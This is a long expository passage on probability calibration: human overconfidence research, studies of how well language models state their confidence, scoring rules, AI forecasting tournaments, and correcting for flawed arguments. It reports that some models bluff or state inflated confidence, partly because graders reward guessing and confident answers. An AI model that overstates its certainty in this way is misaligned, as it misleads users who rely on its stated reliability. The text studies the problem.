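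### Misleading questions and the hard-easy effect

Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the quizzes used to measure it. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argue in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that people judge their own knowledge well, but that researchers test them on unusual questions.

In their theory, someone asked which of two German cities is larger first tries to remember the populations. If she can, she is 100% confident. Otherwise she looks for a clue, such as whether one of the cities has a team in the top football league. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 people in 1988–89, a city with a team was larger than a city without one in 91% of pairs. A person who has learned this from experience will be 91% confident in the clue, and on randomly chosen pairs she will be right 91% of the time. But quiz writers like surprising facts. If half their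 questions are about exceptions to the rule, she will still be 91% confident but right only 50% of the time.

Researchers can test this by choosing questions at random, for example by listing all the large cities in a country and drawing pairs. Juslin and colleagues compared 35 sets of questions chosen this way with 95 sets that researchers had selected by other methods or had not fully described.

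| | Random questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Hit rate | 72% | 64% |
| Average overconfidence (points) | 1 | 9 |

People were equally confident in both cases, but overconfident only on the questions that researchers had not drawn at random. Ignoring direction, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was three points for random questions and ten for the others, so the result isn't due to large errors in opposite directions cancelling out.

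Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky had already offered another explanation in 1992. Randomly selected questions tend to be easier, and people are usually overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The switch typically comes when people get about 75% of the answers right. To show that random selection does not eliminate overconfidence, Griffin and Tversky asked people to compare US states on population, voting rates and education. These comparisons were harder. People got 68%, 51% and 49% of them right, respectively, and their average confidence was higher than their hit rate on all three topics.

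Juslin and colleagues answered by comparing only question sets of equal difficulty. On hard sets, where people got an average of 65% of the questions right, they were overconfident by five percentage points when the questions were chosen at random and by ten when they were not. So the way questions are chosen affects overconfidence even when difficulty is the same, but random selection did not remove all of it.

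They also argue that much of the hard-easy effect comes from how researchers calculate it. For example, four groups of people might all be 75% confident and have a true hit rate of 75%, but by luck two groups score 80% and two score 70%. The groups that scored 70% seem to have had a harder test and to be overconfident by five points, while the other two seem to have had an easier test and to be underconfident by five points. This looks like a perfect hard-easy effect, but it is due entirely to luck. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the questions to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence.

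Random error in people's answers adds to the relation between difficulty and overconfidence, because someone who gets everything right can only be underconfident. When Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 of their own sets of randomly chosen questions for both problems, the relation shrank by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant. They warn that each correction rests on assumptions and that mistakes could add up.

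These results greatly weaken the case for a general bias in quiz answers. They give less support to claims of near certainty, because even in the laboratory's own data from random questions, answers given with 100% confidence were sometimes wrong.

### Narrow ranges that people find useful

Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster suggested in the 1990s that people give narrow ranges because wide ones are useless. Participants in their experiments often preferred a narrow range that just missed the true value to a very wide one that contained it. When told how much wider their 95% ranges would have to be, participants replied that such ranges would be useless.

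McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, give the example of a house that sells for $525,000. Many buyers would rather have been given an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000, which misses the price, than one of $200,000 to $800,000, which includes it. They add that listeners can see at once whether a range is narrow, but may wait years to find out whether it was right. An adviser therefore gets prompt feedback on how informative an estimate is, but hardly any on calibration.

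The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern argue that narrow ranges can be rational because a range is a guess, and a guess has to balance its chance of being true against the number of possibilities it rules out. In their model, a false guess is worth nothing, and a true one is worth J raised to the power of the share of possible answers it excludes, where J measures how much the speaker cares about being informative.

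Suppose three candidates have chances of 45%, 35% and 20%. Naming only the favourite excludes two of the three answers, so that guess has an expected value of 0.45 × J^(2/3). Naming the top two has an expected value of 0.8 × J^(1/3), and saying "one of the three" has a value of 1. If J is 1, only truth matters, and "one of the three" is the best guess. If J is 3, naming the top two is best. Once J is above about 5.6, naming the favourite is best, even though that guess is probably false. People often make guesses like this, and we don't usually think them irrational.

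A narrower range is more informative because it excludes more possible values, so someone who cares about being informative will give up some accuracy to narrow the range. Dorst and Mandelkern simulated people with perfectly calibrated beliefs and found that their supposed 90% ranges began to miss the true value more than 10% of the time when J, the weight given to being informative, was only 3 or 4.

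This would explain some odd results. The Harvard students' ranges missed about equally often at two very different confidence levels, as if the students had hardly noticed the number. McKenzie and colleagues report that when researchers ask people how many of their own 90% ranges are right, people usually give a figure below 90%, so they seem not to believe that these were 90% ranges.

Other evidence is less favourable to the theory. Hansson and colleagues' students gave wider ranges when asked for more confidence, so they were not ignoring the requested level. Kaesler and colleagues cite a study in which changing the purpose of an estimate made no difference to overconfidence, though a speaker who wants to be helpful should take the purpose into account. In their own experiment, people who dislike uncertainty gave narrower ranges, which fits the theory, but this dislike did not reliably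 predict overconfidence once the analysis accounted for memory and general confidence.

The habit of giving narrow, informative ranges can produce a bad answer to a specific question, even if it is sensible in conversation. If a friend asks how many people are coming to dinner, "about ten" is better than "between three and thirty". But if an engineer needs a 99% range for the load on a bridge, a range that misses 40% of the time could get people killed. Paying people by the interval score, which penalises width and misses by an exact formula, is one way to test whether they can drop the habit. If they are only trying to be informative, the payment should bring their ranges much closer to the stated confidence. If it doesn't, they are making a mistake even by their own standards.

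The argument does not justify the explicit odds of 100 to 1 that the volunteers gave in 1977, which were far too high. Dorst and Mandelkern themselves point out that a high probability is no more informative than a low one as an answer to "how confident are you?", because "99%" and "60%" each pick out one number and exclude all the others. Exaggerating therefore does not make the answer more informative in their sense.

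### What experts do with their knowledge

If ignorance were the problem, experts should be better calibrated. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by asking 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals to give 90% ranges for 20 facts about the university and 20 about the technology industry. Each group was expert on one subject and not on the other, so differences in age or education could not easily explain the results.

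Experts had more accurate information than novices but were nearly as overconfident. On questions about percentages, such as the share of students who came from San Diego, the experts' ranges were centred closer to the true value but were also narrower. These differences almost cancelled out, so experts' ranges contained the true value 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41%. On questions about quantities, such as IBM's revenue, the experts' ranges were again better centred and were no narrower. They contained the true value 43% of the time, compared with 36% for novices.

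When McKenzie and colleagues described the percentage questions to another 136 students, the students predicted that experts' ranges would contain the correct answer about 75% of the time and novices' about 48%. They were nearly right about the novices but far too optimistic about the experts.

Yaniv and Foster's theory and naive sampling can both explain why experts give narrower ranges than novices but are not right more often. In naive sampling, an expert may remember cases that are more like the one in question, and therefore closer to the truth and to each other. But if she still thinks of only four, their full range will contain the true value about 60% of the time, the same as for a novice who thinks of four less similar cases.

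Professional auditors did much better in a 1982 study that McKenzie and colleagues describe. Their 98% ranges for account balances contained the true figure 93% of the time. The researchers had trained the auditors in detail and let them revise their answers, so it is unclear how much the auditors' expertise helped.

### Which causes matter at 99%

Naive sampling alone could produce errors as large as those researchers observe in 99% ranges. Someone who reports the full range of the comparable cases they recall would need 199 cases to be right 99% of the time, and hardly anyone can recall that many. With seven cases, they will be wrong 25% of the time. People who also want to be informative would give an even narrower range. The experiments so far don't show whether naive sampling or the wish to be informative matters more.

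Neither explanation accounts for the volunteers who gave odds of 100 to 1 that a particular answer was right. Random error probably contributes, but in the example above it only lowers 99% to about 95%. If the stated log-odds have a standard deviation between 2 and 4, random error would have to make up between about half and two thirds of their variance to lower the figure to 80%. Misleading questions alone could also lower it to 80%, but only if they accounted for nearly a fifth of all the answers given at 99% and all of those answers were wrong.

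These causes can each be small and still add up to a large shortfall. If one in ten answers given with 99% confidence is a wrong answer to a misleading question, and random error lowers the hit rate on the rest to 95%, the overall hit rate is about 85%. That is close to the 87% that volunteers achieved in 1977 after a lecture on probability.

Neglected objections are a less convincing explanation for overconfidence at 99%. Koriat and colleagues' volunteers were still overconfident after listing their reasons, mostly on answers they had rated at 90% or 100%. A possible reason, based on Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory, is that people who say 99% are probably relying on a direct memory of the answer, since a clue that works 91% of the time can't justify that much confidence. Such memories are sometimes false, and someone who clearly remembers a false fact may have no objections to list. When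 the 99% comes from a calculation instead, the model behind it can also be wrong.

Most studies that used randomly chosen questions asked for percentages, which are too coarse near certainty. A better test would ask people for odds on such questions, then ask them again a few weeks later. Choosing the questions at random would remove the excess of misleading ones, and comparing each person's two answers would show how much of their confidence was random error.

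## How well language models know when they are right

A language model is a program that calculates a probability for every possible next word, or fragment of a word. Researchers can ask one thousands of questions in an afternoon, so they can test its confidence against a much longer record than most people ever build up. Many models have been wrong far more often than their stated confidence implied, especially when asked for a range. But in 2026, several AI forecasting systems scored about as well as skilled people.

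### Ways to read a model's confidence

Suppose a question has four possible answers, A to D, and the model picks B. A researcher can look up the probability the model gave to "B" as the next word, called its token probability. She can also ask the model to state, as a percentage, how likely its answer is to be right. For a question with a numerical answer, she can ask for a range. The results often differ because the model calculates token probabilities for every word but produces a percentage or a range only as more text.

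In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This training lowers the model's log score, which is a proper scoring rule, so it favours accurate token probabilities. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people like, and this has tended to damage calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared released versions of six models from before and after this further training. On a standard test of factual knowledge, accuracy rose by about five percentage points on average, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.22. One likely cause is that developers often train models using scores from a second program that imitates human ratings. Earlier research found that such programs give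 confident answers higher scores whether or not they are right.

Token probabilities are also harder to interpret now that models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the model is almost certain to answer "C", so that token gets a high probability however bad the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they compared token probabilities with the percentages that models stated. In the three models they could check, the token probabilities tended to be higher and were slightly less well calibrated. Many companies don't reveal token probabilities, so most recent studies ask models for a percentage or a range.

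### Ranges from small models

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested language models' confidence ranges with FermiEval, a set of rough-estimate questions from a school science competition. One question asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer is given as an exponent of ten, here 13, which means about ten trillion pennies. The main models were small, cheap ones of the time: GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic and a Grok model from xAI. On 500 test questions, their 99% ranges contained the right answer only about 65% of the time.

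Asking for more confidence hardly helped. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, along with the coverage of ranges that the researchers built from its token probabilities. They added the most probable answers to each range until the probabilities summed to the requested level. The last column comes from a theory explained below.

| Requested | Coverage of stated range | Coverage of range from token probabilities | Theory, with a 65% slice |
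|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 58.5% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 61.8% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 64.4% |

With 500 questions, chance typically moves each figure by about two points, so there is little sign that the model's ranges depended on the requested confidence level. The Harvard students' ranges showed the same pattern.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it were using only part of its own probability distribution. Suppose that what the model has learned supports a full bell curve of possible answers. On each query, the model uses only a continuous slice of this curve, which starts at a random place and contains a fixed share β of the total probability. It treats the slice as the whole curve, so when asked for a 99% range, it cuts 0.5% of the slice's probability off each end. If the full curve is accurate, the range will contain the true answer β × 99% of the time.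 When β is 65%, moving from a 90% range to a 99% range raises this rate by only about six percentage points, and no requested confidence level can raise it above 65%.

The theory fits the flat coverage, but other theories would too. A person who reported the full range of five remembered cases would also be right two thirds of the time, as in the naive sampling theory of human overconfidence. The theory also implies that a researcher can recover the full 99% range by asking the same question many times and cutting off the lowest 0.5% and the highest 0.5% of the answers. Checking this would be a better test, but it would take several hundred queries per question.

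The token probabilities offer some support for the theory, because the ranges calculated from them were wider than the ones the model stated. But even these wider ranges contained only 90% of the correct answers, when they should have contained 99%. The model's full probability distribution may therefore be wrong too, although the researchers could see only the 20 most probable tokens, so missing tokens at the ends of the distribution could also explain the shortfall.

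### Larger models and population statistics

The small models of 2025 are out of date, but larger ones have also given ranges that are much too narrow. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues asked eleven models for 95% ranges on 400 statistics about health, personality, jobs and salaries. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1; Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; Gemini 3 Pro and Flash; and two DeepSeek models. Depending on the model and its settings, the ranges contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time.

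Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges covered 42.6% of the values, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku. Letting a model reason for longer made its ranges wider on average but didn't reliably improve coverage. In a small trial, web search made estimates worse overall, and Claude Sonnet's typical error more than doubled.

The wording of the prompts may explain some of the shortfall. One question asked for the percentage of Germans who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", without saying where "extremely high" begins. The example prompt also asked for a "95% confidence interval". In a survey report, this usually describes only the error from questioning a sample instead of everyone, which is tiny when the sample is large. A model that imitates such reports will give a range far too narrow to express its own uncertainty about a figure it has never seen. Still, a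 user who asks for a 95% range in these words will get the same misleading answer. In this study and FermiEval, widening the ranges according to past errors brought coverage close to the requested level, so the errors were regular enough to correct.

### Stated percentages

Like people, models have done better when they only have to judge how likely an answer is to be right. Michael and colleagues published their analysis plan in advance and tested eleven models on six sets of questions. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4). The other six were ordinary chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1). Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%.

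This average combines overconfidence on hard questions with underconfidence on easy ones, the same hard-easy effect that psychologists find in people. To study it, the team wrote a test called LifeEval. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the correct probability from US life tables, so luck did not affect the scores and they could vary the difficulty without changing the subject. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the correct figure was 9.6%. Within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the correct figure was 92.0%.

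The reasoning models were much better calibrated than the chat models on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.15. The chat models' confidence barely fell as the questions got harder. In the most extreme case, Claude Haiku 3, overconfidence rose by a full point for each point of added difficulty. The reasoning models also gave finer estimates, though 61% of their percentages were still multiples of five, compared with 91% for the chat models. A model that rounds this way can't distinguish 99% from 100%.

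Hobor and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from more reasoning, varied how long the same model reasoned. Michael and colleagues compared different models, and the reasoning models were mostly newer and more capable, so the two results may not conflict. How much reasoning helps also depends on the question. A model can calculate a lifespan probability from facts it has learned, but it can't work out a survey result it never saw, however long it reasons.

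*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found a similar effect of difficulty in twelve models. Average confidence minus accuracy ranged across models from −3 to 41 percentage points on standard tasks and from 20 to 63 on hard tasks, so every model was overconfident on the hard tasks. A model that seems well calibrated on everyday questions can therefore be badly overconfident on difficult ones, where a user is more likely to need its help.

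Some newer models are slightly underconfident on questions they mostly answer correctly. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 answered between 82% and 84% of 500 medical exam questions correctly and that its stated confidence was slightly lower than its accuracy, while the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were overconfident. When the researchers replaced the right answer with "insufficient information", some of the five models they tested still chose wrong answers with high confidence.

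ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used 200 unpublished questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in the right place at the right time, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Someone who guesses at random among the four options and says 25% each time gets an average Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 15 models, with 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 0.105.

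Five models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, scoring 0.367, although it was one of Google's newer models at the time. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either about 25% or 80% to 100%, and too many of the confident ones were wrong. The rankings reflect accuracy as well as calibration, and one volunteer is a weak standard for human performance.

### Answers presented as the model's own

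Language models can state more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 by placing a proposed answer to a question either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier reply. Stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The gap was 35 points for the larger Qwen3 and less than two for the larger Llama. When the models chose a phrase such as "somewhat high" instead of a number, the average gap was 27 points.

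The wording was the same in both cases, so the answer itself did not cause the higher confidence. Presenting a model's answer as the user's also improved calibration, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers showed the models all four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. On such a test, almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence will improve its calibration.

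### Confidence in late 2026

Results from late 2026 show that strong models can still estimate their own chances of success badly. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. In August, the model estimated its probability of solving each problem, and it then spent about three weeks working on them. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model had predicted that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine, with proofs checked by computer.

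| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

Solving nine open problems is impressive, but the probabilities were far too high. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. They were still useful for choosing what to work on, because a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71% of the time.

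The model probably looked more overconfident because it chose only problems with estimates above 50%. If its estimates contain random errors, this selection keeps many that are too high. Like the bridge players who mispredicted their own sessions, the model was predicting its own performance rather than judging whether an answer was true. According to the researchers, it often mistook a plausible first step for a full proof. The study can't test 99% claims because the highest probability in the main analysis was 90%.

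*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports an even worse result for six leading models on a narrow task, guessing the age of an answer's author. For five of them, answers given with higher confidence were no more likely to be correct, or were even less likely. Average confidence differed widely between models, so a high number mainly reflected which model had produced it.

### Rewards for guessing and for honest confidence

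Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models learn to bluff because of how they are usually tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know" does. A developer who wants a high score will prefer a model that always guesses.

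"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes announcing a confidence threshold t, then giving one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is above t. The penalty is three points at a threshold of 75% and 99 points at 99%. At the 99% threshold, a model that is right 95% of the time would lose an average of four points per answer.

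The argument explains why models answer when they should decline, but not why they claim to be sure. A model could guess and add that it is only 10% confident. The best models in ConfidenceBench did something similar on unanswerable questions, usually stating 25% confidence. But if training rewards only the answer, nothing makes the stated percentage more accurate, and human raters may push it up.

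A more direct remedy is to score the percentage itself. *ConfTuner* (2025), by Yibo Li, Miao Xiong and colleagues, trains models on the Brier score of their stated confidence. Developers can also combine this with a reward for correct answers. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the stated confidence. The reward is then

y − (p − y)²

If an answer has probability q of being right, stating p = q gives the highest expected reward, which is q². This rises with q, so the model still does best to choose the answer most likely to be right and state that probability.

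The Brier score penalizes exaggeration only slightly near the top of the scale, so the incentive to state confidence honestly is weak there. A model that says 99% and is right 90% of the time would improve its expected score about twice as much by raising its accuracy to 91% and stating 91% as by only lowering its stated confidence to 90%.

The log score penalizes false near-certainty much more heavily than the Brier penalty, but simply substituting one for the other can reward wrong answers. A model that honestly reports a 50% chance of being right would expect a reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could get zero by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. The absurd answer has the higher expected reward whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Training a model to make reliable 99% claims without making its answers worse therefore takes more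 than choosing a proper score.

### Forecasting tournaments

AI systems look much better in forecasting tournaments. In summer 2026, Metaculus compared ten of its professional forecasters with the ten best of 274 AI systems, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Points are 100 times the difference in log score, so on yes-or-no questions the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability less than 1% higher, in relative terms, than the bots did. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points, which corresponds to probabilities about 22% higher. Individual professionals still took the top four places in summer 2026.

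ForecastBench also compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolating their performance. By November, Alexander (2026) had written in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

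Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the systems may partly be copying prediction markets, and reports that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection matters because market prices are already well calibrated. A system that copies them will be too, even if it can't judge its own uncertainty on a question that no market covers.

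These results compare overall scores, which can be equal even if one side is less well calibrated near 99%. Calibration curves are reported less often. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged the forecasts of seven models for football matches and found that the curves broadly followed the diagonal, with several deviations but no consistent bias. But football matches rarely justify 99% confidence in any result. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from Kalshi, and Claude Opus 4.5 got a Brier score of 0.227, not much better than always saying 50%. The paper gives a typical Brier score of 0.15 to 0.20 and an ECE of 0.03 to 0.05 for superforecasters on similar questions, and concludes that models were further behind superforecasters in calibration than in accuracy.

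Most winning bots search for news, average several forecasts, correct the result using past errors, and limit how high or low their probabilities can go, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. A bot's good record is therefore weak evidence that a single model's 99% in a chat is reliable, just as a market's good record is weak evidence that any one of its traders is reliable.

Capping makes sense under the log score. For events that happen 99% of the time, a bot that says 98% loses an average of 0.3 points per question on Metaculus's scale, while one that says 99.9% loses 1.4. But a bot that never goes above 98% never makes a 99% claim, so its record can't be used to check whether such claims would be right. Removing the cap wouldn't provide an answer quickly, because even a bot with a perfect record would need 299 questions, and the spring contest between bots and professionals had 99.

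## Allowing for error in the argument behind the number

Capping every forecast at 98% is a crude way to allow for mistakes. A more exact way is to estimate how likely the argument behind a number is to be flawed, and what you would believe if it were. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked this out for scientific reports on catastrophic risks. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability of the catastrophe if the report's own reasoning is sound. Its readers need the probability allowing for the chance that the reasoning isn't sound. If X is the event and A means "the argument is sound", the two are related by

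P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose an engineer calculates a 99.99% probability that a bridge will hold a certain load. You think there is a 2% chance that the calculation has a serious flaw, and if it does, you would give the bridge a 50% chance of holding. Your overall probability that it holds is then 0.9999 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 98.99%. This makes failure about a hundred times as likely as the engineer calculated, and nearly all of that risk comes from the possible flaw. If she refined her calculation until it gave 99.9999%, your overall probability would only rise from 98.99% to 99.00%.

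The correction matters much less for moderate probabilities. If the calculation had given 70%, the overall figure would be 69.6%. But a single argument can justify 99% confidence only if the chance that it is flawed, multiplied by the chance that its conclusion is false if it is flawed, is less than 1%.

### How often scientific arguments fail

Ord and his co-authors used retractions to estimate how often papers are seriously flawed. Journals in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, had retracted about six papers in every 100,000. An earlier study estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal's papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Ord and his co-authors treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because journals retract papers only for errors that are important and easy to notice.

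The estimate is rough because some retractions are for misconduct, and because a typical biomedical paper is a poor comparison for a safety report that physicists have checked knowing the whole planet could be at risk. Ord and colleagues accept that error rates may differ between fields and may be lower in the hard sciences.

Ord and colleagues also divide the ways an argument can fail into errors of calculation, model and theory. Calculation errors are the easiest to count. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues suggest that one error per 1,000 simple calculations is reasonable for people who assess risks. The chance of a mistake grows with the length of the argument. One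 analysis of a particle collider needed about 30 steps, and even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere.

A model can leave out something important even when the people who built it understand the theory. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. The theory itself can also be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is more than a hundred times older. Nobody knew at the time that radioactive decay was heating the planet, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

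A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, an influential analysis estimated a risk of less than two in a billion per year that the collider would create a dangerous form of matter that might convert the whole Earth. The analysis relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the planets and stars we see. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because observers can only be living on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and got a risk of less than one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues present the episode as proof that important safety arguments can contain flaws that experts miss. It does show that, but correcting the flaw did not change the conclusion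 that the collider was safe.

### What to believe if the argument is flawed

The other number in the formula, the probability of X if the argument is flawed, is harder to choose. The blogger Scott Alexander discussed it in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), using an imaginary election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Alexander would be much less confident, because political scientists get confused, programs have bugs, and website staff accidentally swap the candidates' names, all more often than once in a billion times.

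Alexander argues that without the model, we would have no reason to be anywhere near certainty, even if a bug is as likely to have made the figure too low as too high. If the model is broken, we should go back to what we believed before we saw it, which for an election between two unknown candidates is 50%. If a man told you that an angel had appeared to him and given the incumbent the same 999,999,999 chances in a billion, you wouldn't adopt the figure just because it could be wrong in either direction.

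A footnote to the same post shows that the fallback is hard to choose. Incumbents in the US Congress win about 90% of the time, so someone who knows only that a candidate is the incumbent should perhaps fall back to 90% instead. The table shows how much this choice matters for an argument that yields 99.99%.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Overall, if the fallback is 10% | Overall, if the fallback is 50% | Overall, if the fallback is 90% |
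|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.90% | 99.94% | 99.98% |
| 2% | 98.19% | 98.99% | 99.79% |
| 10% | 90.99% | 94.99% | 98.99% |

An argument with a 10% chance of being flawed and a fallback probability of 90% supports the same overall confidence as one with a 2% chance of being flawed and a fallback probability of 50%. Estimating the chance of a flaw carefully is therefore no use if the fallback is set to 50% because it sounds neutral.

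A better fallback is the probability you would give, based on your other evidence, if a reliable person told you only that the argument had a serious flaw. In 2016, a reader of Sam Wang's 99% forecast might have allowed a 20% chance that it underestimated the polls' shared error. The natural fallback was the 72% that Wang's method gave with FiveThirtyEight's larger estimate of that error. The overall probability would have been 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 72%, or about 94%, close to the 93% that Wang reached by election day.

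In some cases, the probability you would use if your argument were wrong is as extreme as the original figure. If a billion people enter a lottery, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion. You may have misunderstood how the lottery works, or it may be fixed, but you have no reason to think it is fixed in Bob's favour. The chance that you are wrong therefore doesn't raise his chance of winning.

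Alexander found a creationist calculation online that he calls "possibly the most wrong anyone has ever been". It put the odds against a living cell's parts coming together by chance at 10 to the power 4,478,296 to one, and concluded that God had almost certainly made the cell. Biologists don't think that cells arose by all their parts meeting at random, so the number has almost nothing to do with the question, even though the arithmetic may well be right.

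The two unknowns in the formula are also connected, because when a paper claims near certainty and its conclusion is false, its argument is nearly always flawed. Suppose that 1,000 papers each claim near certainty and that ten of the conclusions are false. Those ten arguments are presumably flawed. If 20 arguments for true conclusions are flawed as well, then 3% of all the arguments are flawed, and a third of the flawed ones have false conclusions. Researchers could measure the share of flawed arguments with false conclusions by checking the conclusions of papers with known errors. Ord and colleagues have data on how often arguments are flawed but not on how often flawed arguments have false conclusions. They admit that for the riskiest physics experiments "we really have very little idea" what probability to use if the argument is flawed.

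### Ten thousand equally confident statements

In his 2008 essay *Infinite Certainty*, Eliezer Yudkowsky tests a claim of 99.99% confidence by asking whether you could make 10,000 independent, equally confident statements and be wrong only about once. He doubts this for "53 is a prime number" but thinks it might be possible for 2 + 2 = 4, which is simple and agreed on by everyone.

Higher figures quickly become absurd by this test. At 99.9999%, he calculates, you would need to make a million statements, which would take about a year at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. At 99.9999999999%, you would need a trillion, which he says would take a hundred human lifetimes. At the same pace, it would take about 950,000 years, or some 12,000 lifetimes. If anything, the correct figure strengthens his argument.

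Peter de Blanc's bets on prime numbers, which Yudkowsky cites, show how such mistakes happen. De Blanc first asked a friend how likely it was that 81,241 is prime. The friend said "Very", although it is 137 × 593, but he didn't bet on it. He then spent about five minutes negotiating the terms of a bet on 7, including what would count as an unfair technicality. By the end he was answering within seconds. He correctly turned down 27, 33, 39 and 49, then accepted 51, which is 3 × 17, after eight seconds. He had judged 16 of the 17 numbers he was offered from 7 to 51 correctly, and nothing in the conversation suggests that 51 felt any different to him from 47.

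Critics of the essay replied that one lapse at midnight is weak evidence of how sure a careful person can be that a single number is prime. The square root of 53 is less than 8, so if 53 isn't prime, it must be divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. It ends in 3, which rules out 2 and 5. The nearest multiples of 3 are 51 and 54, and the nearest multiples of 7 are 49 and 56. A commenter who followed much the same steps judged that 53 could fail to be prime only if he were insane, and put the chance of that below one in 10,000.

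We can check this with the argument-error formula. Suppose you make one slip per 1,000 simple calculations, as Ord and colleagues suggest. Four divisions then give a 0.4% chance of a slip. If you did slip, the chance that 53 is composite would be about 3/8, because three of the eight odd numbers between 40 and 60 that don't end in 5 are composite. Multiplying the two gives a 0.15% chance that 53 is composite, so one quick check justifies about 99.85% confidence. That is below 99.99%, as Yudkowsky thought. But if you check again by a different method with the same error rate, and the errors are independent, your confidence rises to about 99.9994%. Most people can also consult a table of primes or a computer. So the critics are right about 53, although the first check alone would not have been enough.

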